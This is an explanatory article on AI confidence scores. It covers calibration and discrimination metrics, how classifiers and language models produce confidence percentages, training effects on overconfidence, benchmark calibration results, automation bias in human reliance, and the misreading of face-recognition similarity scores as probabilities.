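# Numerical confidence scores in AI systems and the appearance of objectivity

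## What a confidence score claims, and what it would mean for it to mislead

A confidence score is a number or label that an AI system attaches to an output to indicate how likely that output is to be right. An image classifier returns one with a diagnosis, a program that routes customer messages returns one with a department, and a chatbot will include one in its answer on request. The person who has to act on the output, perhaps a doctor or a claims handler, sees the score when making a decision but usually can't check it. A common worry is that a score such as 83% makes an output look more objective than it is, and leads people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Machine-learning researchers have mostly studied whether the scores are accurate, while psychologists and human–computer interaction researchers have studied how people use them.

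AI systems calculate confidence scores in quite different ways, and some of the percentages they display are not confidence scores. For example, a "93% match" from face-recognition software measures how similar two faces look to the program, not the probability that they belong to the same person.

### What would make 83% the right figure

Suppose a system examines a photograph of a mole and returns "benign, 83%". A biopsy can show whether the mole is benign, but not whether 83% was the correct figure, since even an accurate 83% goes with a wrong answer 17 times in 100. Testing the figure requires collecting many outputs with that score and counting how many were right. If about 83 in every 100 were, the score was accurate.

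Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) uses weather forecasts as an example. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on roughly 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, and as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) puts it, calibration "says nothing about any single answer".

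A score's accuracy therefore depends a good deal on which group it is applied to. Brom and Weigang tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among options described in text and returns a probability for each. They used English requests to set a confidence cut-off above which at least 95% of answers should be right, then applied it to 51 other combinations of language and region. The cut-off met the 95% target in 8 of them. Similarly, a score of 83% that was accurate for one hospital's patients may be well off at another, with nothing on the screen to show it.

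To summarise calibration over the whole range of scores, researchers usually compute the expected calibration error, or ECE. Naeini and colleagues introduced it in 2015, and later work mostly takes it from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). One sorts the outputs into bands by confidence, finds the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands that hold more outputs:

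$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of outputs, $n_b$ the number in band $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ the share of those that were right and $\text{conf}(b)$ their average confidence. Zero means perfect calibration. Pavlovic works through an example with nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads:

| Confidence band | Outputs | Average confidence | Right | Gap (points) | Gap × share of outputs |
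|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 2 | 54.5% | 1 (50%) | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 60–80% | 4 | 68.8% | 3 (75%) | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| 80–100% | 3 | 86.7% | 2 (66.7%) | 20.0 | 6.7 |
| **ECE** | 9 | | | | **10.4** |

The error also depends on the choice of bands. With bands ten points wide instead of twenty, the same nine answers give an error of about 18 points or about 24, depending on which band includes the answer at exactly 70%. Nine answers is a very small sample, but Brom and Weigang note that in real use, too, the result depends on the bands and comes out too high when each band has few outputs. An ECE is hard to interpret without the number of test cases.

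### Calibrated, and no help in finding the errors

A system that is right on 83% of its cases and gives every one of them a score of 83% is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its scores don't help a person tell which answers are wrong. In Pavlovic's starker example, seven of ten pictures show cats, and a model that returns "cat, 70%" every time gets an ECE of zero without using the pictures.

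These systems lack discrimination, the degree to which a confidence score separates right outputs from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025) call this metacognitive sensitivity in *Beyond Accuracy*. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is a coin flip, and 1 is perfect separation. When every answer has 83% confidence, every draw is a tie, and ties count as half a win, so the AUROC is 0.5.

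A second system might also be right on 83 of 100 cases, but assign 95% confidence to 80 of the cases and 35% to the other 20. If both figures are accurate, 76 of the 80 are right and 7 of the 20, so its ECE is also zero. But a reviewer with time to check 20 cases would now find 13 of the 17 errors by checking the ones at 35%, whereas a random 20 would contain three or four. The system's AUROC is 0.84.

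Real scores can also be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Srey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests ten ways of scoring a language model's answers. One uses the probability that the model assigns to its own answer being true. For Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, this score had an ECE of 38 points on science questions. Refitting it against known right and wrong answers reduced the ECE to under 3 points but left the AUROC at 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. For Qwen-3-4B, another small model, the same kind of score had an ECE of 56 points and an AUROC of 0.84 on questions about obscure people and things. It ranked the answers well, even though its values were badly wrong when taken at face value.

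Refitting could fix calibration but not discrimination, as measured by AUROC. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which doesn't change when they are all stretched or shifted together. Li and Steyvers conclude that developers can often repair calibration afterwards, while better discrimination typically requires changes to the model or its training.

For someone deciding case by case whether to follow an AI, its discrimination may matter more than a few points of accuracy. Li and Steyvers model a person who follows the AI whenever its chance of being right, given its confidence, is higher than the person's own. A less accurate AI with better discrimination can then lead to better decisions than a more accurate AI that discriminates less well. This advantage disappears when the person is only guessing, because the best policy is then to follow the AI every time, and only its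 accuracy matters. The model also assumes that the person judges their own accuracy unusually well and interprets the AI's score ideally, which real readers are unlikely to do.

### How much evidence the last digit needs

"83%" is more precise than "about 80%", in the sense that it states the value more finely. Whether it is more accurate is a separate matter, and depends on how many past cases stand behind it. If a share $\theta$ of the answers at some confidence level is right, and someone estimates that share from $n$ past cases, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that. Around 83% it works out as follows:

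| Past cases at this confidence level | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 100 | ± 7.4 points |
| 500 | ± 3.3 points |
| 2,400 | ± 1.5 points |
| 21,700 | ± 0.5 points |

With 100 past cases, an observed accuracy of 83% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 76% to 90%. Distinguishing 83% from 82% and 84% requires a margin of half a point, which takes more than 20,000 cases. All of these cases must be at that level of confidence. If one output in twenty is, collecting 2,400 of them requires a test set of 48,000. A developer who assumes that accuracy rises smoothly with confidence can use evidence from neighbouring levels and need fewer cases, but then the last digit depends partly on that assumption.

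Claims of high accuracy take many test cases to support. Brom and Weigang calculate that supporting "at least 99% right" with 95% credibility requires a minimum of 298 cases with no errors, while "at least 95%" requires 58. They also tested the practice of picking the first cut-off at which observed accuracy reaches the target, with no margin for statistical error. This method fell short of the target in 147 of 190 evaluations, while a method with a statistical safety margin met it in all 190.

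If 83 of 100 past cases were right, 83% is a better single estimate than 80%, and rounding loses a little information. If the 3 misleads readers, it does so because of what they infer from it. They might think, for example, that someone has measured the rate that precisely, or that the system worked out the figure for this mole when in fact it gives every mole the same figure.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

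Studies of whether readers draw such inferences and act on them measure both trust, which is an attitude towards a system, and reliance, which is what people do with its advice. The two are easy to confuse. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review experiments on AI-assisted decisions and point out that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Asking people about their trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing which advice they accept or reject.

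Reliance can go wrong in two directions:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | good outcome | underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | overreliance | good outcome |

Underreliance can be just as harmful as overreliance, though overreliance gets most of the attention. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

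Automation bias, a narrower concept than overreliance, is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice when one's own judgement or other available evidence was better. Someone who accepts a wrong answer from a system that is usually right, and has no way of knowing better, is not necessarily biased. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes in full the classic definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "replacement for vigilant information seeking". The definition covers errors of commission, where people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. A confidence score is mainly relevant to errors of commission, since an alert that never appears has no score.

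One way to measure automation bias is to count how often people abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate beside each patch. The experts abandoned correct first judgements for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%, but their overall performance still improved with the AI. In an older experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts from prescribing software cut participants' errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. Ignoring how dangerous each error was, the software would have had to be wrong in very roughly 40% of cases before it did more harm than good. Finding automation bias in an experiment does not by itself show that people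 would do better without the machine.

The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

### Separating the worry into claims

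*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) says of numbers that "especially in machines they can imply precision when it is not warranted". This claim draws on linguistic research into how people use round and exact numbers, so it is more a reasonable inference than a measurement of how people read AI output. The worry usually extends beyond precision and combines three claims that need different tests.

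1. A number makes an output seem more objective. Perceived objectivity is how far people take an output to be measured and impartial, and not a judgement that could have come out otherwise. To test the claim, show people the same output with and without a number and ask them.
2. A number makes people give the output more weight. Here the test is behaviour. If someone first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 50, they have moved half of the way, and one can compare that movement with and without the number.
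3. The added weight causes more wrong decisions. Testing this takes cases with known answers, and a count of decisions that went wrong because of the number and of those that it put right.

People may see a confidence score as objective, rely on it, or make worse decisions because of it, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. They may regard a percentage as thoroughly scientific and still follow their own opinion. They may rely on it because they are in a hurry, with no view about its objectivity. They may also rely on it and make better decisions as a result.

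Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw confidence scores averaging 60%, another 70% and another 80%. The three groups reported about the same trust in the AI, but they adopted its advice at rates of 40%, 57% and 70% respectively. The advice improved accuracy by 12 points in the 70% group, whose scores matched the AI's accuracy, and by only about 7 in each of the others. Inflated scores led people to accept more wrong advice, and deflated scores led them to reject more correct advice. Every group saw a percentage, so the study doesn't show how people would have done without one.

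Whether giving an output more weight because of its confidence score does harm depends on how accurate the score is and how accurate the person is without it. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right, then starts to follow every output with a confidence score of 83%. The doctor will get 13 more cases right per 100 if those outputs are right 83% of the time, but 10 fewer if they are right only 60% of the time.

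## How AI systems produce the number

Outputs marked 83% may be right 83% of the time or only 60%, depending a good deal on how the system produced the figure. An image classifier calculates it from raw scores with a fixed formula. With a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, a developer can use the probabilities by which the model chooses its words, ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model for a percentage. These methods can give quite different figures for the same answer.

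### From raw scores to percentages

Before it returns an answer, a classifier computes a raw score (a "logit") for each possible class. For a photograph of a mole these might be 2.09 for "benign" and 0.50 for "malignant". Raw scores have no natural unit and can be negative. Most classifiers turn them into percentages with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of class $i$, $p_i$ is its share of the total, and the sum is over all classes. The temperature $T$ is a positive number that equals 1 by default. The exponentials make every value positive, and dividing by their sum makes the shares add up to 100%.

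With two classes, only the gap between the raw scores matters. If the gap is $d$, the leading class gets $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$. The mole's gap is 1.59, which gives:

| Temperature | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 4% |
| 1 | 83% | 17% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 4 | 60% | 40% |

"Benign" ranks first at every temperature, so the choice of $T$ doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy, but it determines whether the screen shows 96% or 60%. The formula doesn't take into account how often such outputs turn out to be right. The percentages must also add up to 100% across the listed classes, so if someone uploads a photograph of a shirt button, the mole classifier will still divide 100% between "benign" and "malignant", and may give nearly all of it to one of them.

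Training rewards a classifier for putting a high probability on the right class, so the figure isn't arbitrary. But once a large network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can still reduce its training loss by widening the gaps between the raw scores it gives the classes. That raises the percentages without making the answers more accurate. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* gave this as one reason large networks are overconfident.

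### Correcting the figure with held-out cases

Temperature scaling is about the simplest correction there is. A developer runs the finished classifier on cases with known answers that played no part in its training, and looks for the $T$ at which the percentages fit the outcomes best. Usually that means the $T$ that gives the right answers, $y_n$, the highest total log-probability:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_T \sum_n \log p_{y_n}(T)$$

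Suppose 100 held-out photographs all have a gap of 1.59, and the classifier is right about 69 of them. The best temperature is then 2, because at $T = 2$ a gap of 1.59 gives a confidence of 69%. From then on the developer divides every raw score by 2.

A temperature is a single number, so estimating it doesn't take many cases. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, sorted customer messages into 77 categories with Jev, the commercial model that Brom and Weigang tested across languages. Answers with a score of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those scored between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. A temperature fitted on 50 labelled messages cut the error in the scores by a third. This is one run by a small firm on one public dataset, so it is best taken as an illustration. The remaining error also illustrates a limit of the method. A single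 temperature moves all the percentages towards an even split or all of them away from it, so it can't fix a system that is overconfident on some cases and underconfident on others.

The correction can also stop working when the cases change. Suppose a second hospital installs the mole classifier but has an older camera, and the classifier is right only 60% of the time there when the gap is 1.59. The correct temperature for that hospital would be 4. The software will keep dividing by 2 and showing 69% until someone collects labelled photographs from the second hospital and refits $T$.

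With two classes, temperature scaling does not change discrimination, but with more classes it can slightly change the order of the scores. Suppose the leading class is 1 point ahead of its only serious competitor in one case, and 2 points ahead of three tied competitors in another. At $T = 1$ the first case gets 73% and the second 71%. At $T = 0.5$ they get 88% and 95%, which reverses their order.

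### The probabilities behind a language model's words

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software uses these to pick the next token. The "temperature" setting that developers can adjust on many chatbots is the same $T$ used in softmax. In this sense a language model is a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens, and it computes probabilities for every token in its answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies that sell access to their best models often withhold these probabilities.

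For a multiple-choice question, one can compare the model's probabilities for the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D". Longer answers are harder to score, partly because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ten tokens at 95% each give about 60%, while a single token at 95% gives 95%. The same answer can also be worded in several ways. If "Paris" has a probability of 50% and "It is Paris" has 40%, the model gives the same answer at least 90% of the time, but neither wording has a probability above 50%. Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to produce a piece of text, which may or may not correspond to how likely the text is to be true.

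One method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "true" as the confidence score. Srey and colleagues tested this kind of score on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-3-4B. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2022 that found models can sometimes evaluate their own answers this way.

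### Agreement among repeated answers

Because a language model chooses each token partly at random, it can give different answers to the same question. If it gives the same answer in nine attempts out of ten, its confidence score can be set at 90%. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) defines the confidence of a claim as the share of the model's other answers that do not contradict it. The method uses a second program to check for contradictions, so differences in wording alone don't lower the score.

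Measuring agreement across repeated answers doesn't require access to token probabilities, but each repeat takes as much computation as the original answer. The score is also imprecise when there are few repeats. An agreement rate of 70% from ten answers has a 95% margin of error of roughly 28 points either way, using the same formula as for past cases.

Even strong models vary enough that repeating a task can reveal inconsistency that a single answer doesn't show. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently over repeated attempts and close variants of a task, their average fell to 85.8%.

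A confidence score based on how often a model repeats an answer can be high even when the answer is wrong. A model that learned a wrong date from its training text may give that date ten times out of ten, which would produce a score of 100%.

### A percentage written on request

Most people who see a confidence score from a chatbot will see verbalised confidence, a figure that the model writes in its reply. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets out the usual order. Given a question $x$, the model generates a reasoning trace $r$, then an answer $a$, then a confidence $c$, with each part depending on the text before it. The figure is therefore a draw from

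$$\pi_\theta(c \mid x, r, a)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's distribution over possible next pieces of text. The "83" comes out of the same softmax as the rest of the answer. At no point does the model collect past cases with that score and count how many were right, and a second request may produce a different figure.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) concludes that training on text teaches a model how sure people tend to sound, but not how often people who sound that sure are correct. The paper argues for a rival kind of system built on numerical data, but its description of how the figure arises is correct. Generated text can still carry information, since a model's answers are also generated text and many of them are true. One has to measure how well a written percentage matches accuracy.

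Some evidence suggests that the figures follow habits in the training text. Ulmer and colleagues cite earlier findings that numbers are very unevenly distributed in the kind of text that models learn from, with round numbers more common than others. In their own counts of percentages, 100 was especially frequent in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people expressing complete certainty, while 50 was more frequent in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. Percentages that were common in these texts also tended to be common in the confidence statements of the models they tested, though the correlation was weak to moderate (a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.06 to 0.47). They couldn't check whether the models had been trained on those particular texts. Still, if "90%" is far more common than "83%" in a model's training text, the model may favour 90% regardless of the question. People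 also favour round figures, usually to signal that they are approximating.

*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports a quick experiment in which recent models underestimated their own abilities. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves about the same score on a general index of AI capability. Variengien suggests that such self-descriptions may come more from text about older models than from the model's own record. The experiment did not test confidence in individual answers.

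### How much the request changes the answer

Ulmer and colleagues found 53 papers on verbalised uncertainty since 2022. About 61% of the methods use numbers, and 78% get them by prompting an existing model without further training. To test how stable the results are, they put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and changed only the social setting. In one version the model played an employee trying to impress a boss, and in another a suspect under interrogation. The calibration of the percentages varied drastically between settings, with errors of up to 44 points, and it also varied between academic subjects. All six models are old by now, so the 44-point figure is out of date, but the experiment is a good reason to distrust any calibration figure from a single prompt.

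The language of the question also matters. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared written percentages with token probabilities for seven models on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test in English and African languages. In English, the two were about equally well calibrated. In the African languages, the expected calibration error was 56 points for written percentages and 43 for token probabilities. On a second test, AfriXNLI, the difference was small. In both English and the African languages, written percentages were worse than token probabilities at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The prompt that asked for a percentage also changed the answer on 27% of the African-language questions.

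Other studies get better results from the confidence score that the model writes. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asking an instruction-tuned model directly for its confidence can work better than using token probabilities, but broad comparisons find overconfidence, large effects of the prompt and no method that works best in every case. A result for one model and one prompt is probably weak evidence about other models or prompts.

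Some researchers reverse the procedure, fixing the confidence and letting the model choose how precise to be. Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, asked two OpenAI models for a lower and an upper bound, and told them how sure they should be that the true number lay between the two. Overprecision means giving ranges that are too narrow for the confidence attached to them. For GPT-4o mini, the better of the two, the ranges contained the true number this often:

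| Confidence in the request | Finance | Medicine | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 18% | 61% | 68% |
| 60% | 17% | 60% | 69% |

Changing the requested confidence level made almost no difference to how often the models' ranges contained the right number. In medicine, they did so about 60% of the time at every level, so the "60%" ranges were well calibrated only by coincidence and the "95%" ranges were about 35 points off. Asking the model to reason step by step raised the share of "95%" ranges that contained the right number to 68% in medicine and 80% in general knowledge, but barely changed it in finance. The models tested, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are far behind current models, for which the results may not hold.

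### Faithful to the model or to the facts

A written percentage can match the model's internal confidence, which Eikema and colleagues call faithfulness, or the model's accuracy, which is called calibration. Suppose that on a set of history questions a model gives the same answer in 90% of repeated attempts but is right only 60% of the time. A written figure of 90% would be faithful but 30 points too high, while 60% would be well calibrated but unfaithful.

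Someone deciding whether to act on an answer needs calibration. Faithfulness is easier to train because a developer needs only questions and the model's own repeated answers, not an answer key. It is also valuable in itself, because a chatbot that states one name flatly when half of its other attempts would have given a different name leaves out something a user would want to know.

To measure faithfulness, Eikema and colleagues compare how decisive each claim sounds, $D(a)$, with how consistently the model makes it, $C(a)$. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$ that contains a set of claims $\mathcal{A}(y)$, the score is

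$$F(y \mid x) = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(y)|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}(y)} \bigl|D(a) - C(a)\bigr|$$

The score is an average over bands of confidence. A score of 1 means a model's wording matches its consistency perfectly, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Three small open models scored between 0.52 and 0.53 on trivia questions, which means they sounded about equally sure of everything. Asking them to express their uncertainty raised their scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59.

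### Why rewarding right answers encourages overconfidence

Developers train language models partly by trial and error, with a reward for good answers. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a chance $p$ of being right then earns $p$ on average by answering and nothing by abstaining, so even a 10% guess pays. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, answering earns $p - k(1-p)$, which is positive only when

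$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model does best to answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. Many training schemes and benchmarks have no such penalty. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) say that models are overconfident and make up facts partly because they are always rewarded for answering.

This reward also doesn't depend on any percentage the model writes next to its answer. An answer gets the same reward whether the model writes "60%" or "99%", so nothing in training corrects an inflated figure.

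Human preferences may then push the figures up. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Ulmer and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which reward models rated plain statements higher than statements with added certainty, and gave hedged statements negative ratings. A second study found that reward models gave higher ratings to answers with high stated confidence. But Ulmer and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding that after RLHF the token probabilities were less well calibrated, while the written percentages were better calibrated.

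A developer who wants honest percentages can include them in the reward. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence $c$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the average score is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Lower scores are better, and the score is lowest when $c = p$. A model that is right 60% of the time gets 0.24 if its stated confidence is 60% and 0.33 if it is 90%. Stating too little confidence also worsens the score.

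### Training models to state confidence better

Eikema and colleagues trained models to express their confidence faithfully in words. They took 5,654 trivia questions, sampled ten answers to each, measured how consistent each answer was with the others, and had a second model add a matching phrase, such as "likely" for 55–70% agreement and "very likely" for 80–90%. They then trained the original model on these hedged answers. Faithfulness rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79. For the model they tested most fully, it rose almost as much on two other sets of trivia questions, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points. They report that the approach also works with numbers instead of phrases.

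The trained models' answers can read oddly. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, one answered that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. This faithfully expresses its low confidence in the name it produced, but a person would more likely have said they didn't know. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* points out more generally that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it answers.

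Training against an answer key targets calibration directly, but seems to generalise less well. Yax and colleagues trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. On questions close to the training data, the predictions came to track the models' accuracy. On other subjects, they tracked how consistently the model would pick the same option. The ability to report consistency appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects, while the ability to report accuracy came later and did not carry over. So outside the subjects it trained on, a model with "calibration training" may give a score that is closer to faithful than calibrated, and will still be confident about the mistakes it makes consistently. Temperature scaling has a similar problem at the mole clinic.

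Other methods address the link between the answer and the confidence figure. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* describes two of them. ADVICE (2025) builds on the observation that a model's confidence often doesn't depend on the answer it has just given. ORCE (2026) trains the answer and the confidence separately, then tries to rank the confidence figures correctly. LACIE, a 2024 method in Ulmer and colleagues' survey, adds a second model as a listener and trains the first on whether the listener accepts its right and wrong answers.

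### How well calibrated the leading models are

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Models have to give a confidence percentage with each answer. On Scale Labs' late-2026 results list, the most accurate model answers 54.8% of the questions correctly and has a calibration error of 39 points. The second most accurate answers 46.5% correctly and has an error of 20 points, the lowest on the list. The third has almost the same accuracy as the second but an error of 51 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent addition, is listed with an accuracy of 46.1%, but its calibration error is not given.

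These errors are root-mean-square values, so the gap in each confidence band is squared before averaging. This gives large gaps more weight than the expected calibration error does. If two bands contain the same number of predictions, and one is perfectly calibrated while the other is 40 points off, the expected calibration error is 20 points and the root-mean-square error is about 28.

When *Humanity's Last Exam* came out in early 2025, models typically answered under 10% of its questions correctly, with calibration errors (the gap between stated confidence and accuracy) above 80. On Scale AI's August 2025 leaderboard for the test, the most accurate model answered 25% correctly with a calibration error of 50, and the lowest error of any model was 34.

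The test is also likely to make models look worse than they are in ordinary use. Its organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, which selects for questions that produce confident mistakes. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but they may well make some of the same mistakes. Errors in the answer key also count against a model, since a right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence.

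ffrench-Constant and colleagues give a more flattering picture. In July 2026 they published results for 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, including spatial puzzles, calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. They used the Brier score:

| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
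| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guessing, always stating 25% | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the fifteen models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. A model that stated 100% every time and was wrong on 37% of the questions would score about 0.367. The best models did much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. It scored 0.103, so it must have been at least somewhat more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. The human baseline is a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, which is too little to support a claim that a model is better than humans.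 The models tested predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4.

Within each family, larger models scored better than smaller ones, but newer models weren't always better than older ones. Flash-Lite, the worst of the fifteen models, was among Google's most recent. Nearly all of its stated figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess, which may partly explain the cluster near 25%.

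Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which tied for best here, also had the 51-point error on *Humanity's Last Exam*. The measures and prompts differ between the two tests, but much of the contrast probably comes from the questions. A model that states around 90% confidence in every answer will look well calibrated on a test where it gets 83% right, and badly overconfident on one where it gets 46% right.

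## Percentages that are not the probability of being right

A chatbot's "83% confident" may be badly calibrated, but it is at least an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Other percentages measure something else. A face-recognition "93% match" is a similarity score, and the percentage shown by software that checks essays for AI writing is the share of the text it judges to be AI-written. People can easily mistake either figure for the probability that someone is guilty, and in face recognition that misreading may have helped put innocent people in jail.

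### From a photograph to a score

Police mostly use face recognition to put a name to a stranger in a picture. Lawyers for Robert Dillon, whom Florida police arrested after a false match, describe the process in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). (The ACLU, the American Civil Liberties Union, is helping to represent him.) The complaint gives only one side of his case, but its description of the technology is standard:

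1. An operator uploads a picture of the unknown person, known as the probe image.
2. The software finds the face, sometimes resizes or enhances it, and converts it into a template, which is a list of numbers representing the face.
3. It compares this template with those of the photographs in a database, or gallery, and calculates a similarity score for each.
4. It returns a ranked list of candidates. Depending on the settings, these may be all the people who score above a threshold, or a fixed number of people however low their scores are.

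A common way to compare two templates $a$ and $b$ is to take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Real templates contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the probe's template is (0.6, 0.8) and a stored one is (0.8, 0.6), their cosine similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A developer could display that as 96%, or as 960 out of 1,000. Cosines range from −1 to 1, so another developer might rescale them to 0–100, which would turn 0.96 into 98%. Two templates with nothing in common (a cosine of 0) would then get 50%.

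The scale is a matter of convenience, and the calculation doesn't use how often pairs with that score turn out to be the same person. Dillon's lawyers make the same point about the 93% in his case. They also note that people sometimes call the similarity score a "confidence score", which adds to the confusion.

### One search, ten million comparisons

Suppose, with invented figures, that police search a gallery of 10 million photographs, each of a different person. They set the threshold so that 1 in 100,000 pairs of different people will score above it by mistake. One search makes 10 million comparisons, so at this false match rate about 100 innocent people will score above the threshold. If the culprit does too, the search returns about 101 names, and one drawn at random has about a 1% chance of being the culprit's. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, the chance is zero.

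The similarity score doesn't reveal any of this. A candidate might have a score of 93 whether the gallery holds a thousand people or ten million, and whether or not the culprit is among them. What differs is the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is among the cases examined. With the same false match rate, the size of the gallery has this effect:

| People in the gallery | Innocent people above the threshold, per search | Share of listed people who are the culprit |
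|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 1% |

The last column pools many searches, and assumes that the culprit is always in the gallery and always passes the threshold.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that leaves room for other evidence. To get the odds that a candidate is the culprit, one multiplies the odds before the search by the strength of the match:

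$$\frac{P(\text{culprit} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{innocent} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{culprit})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{innocent})} \times \frac{P(\text{culprit})}{P(\text{innocent})}$$

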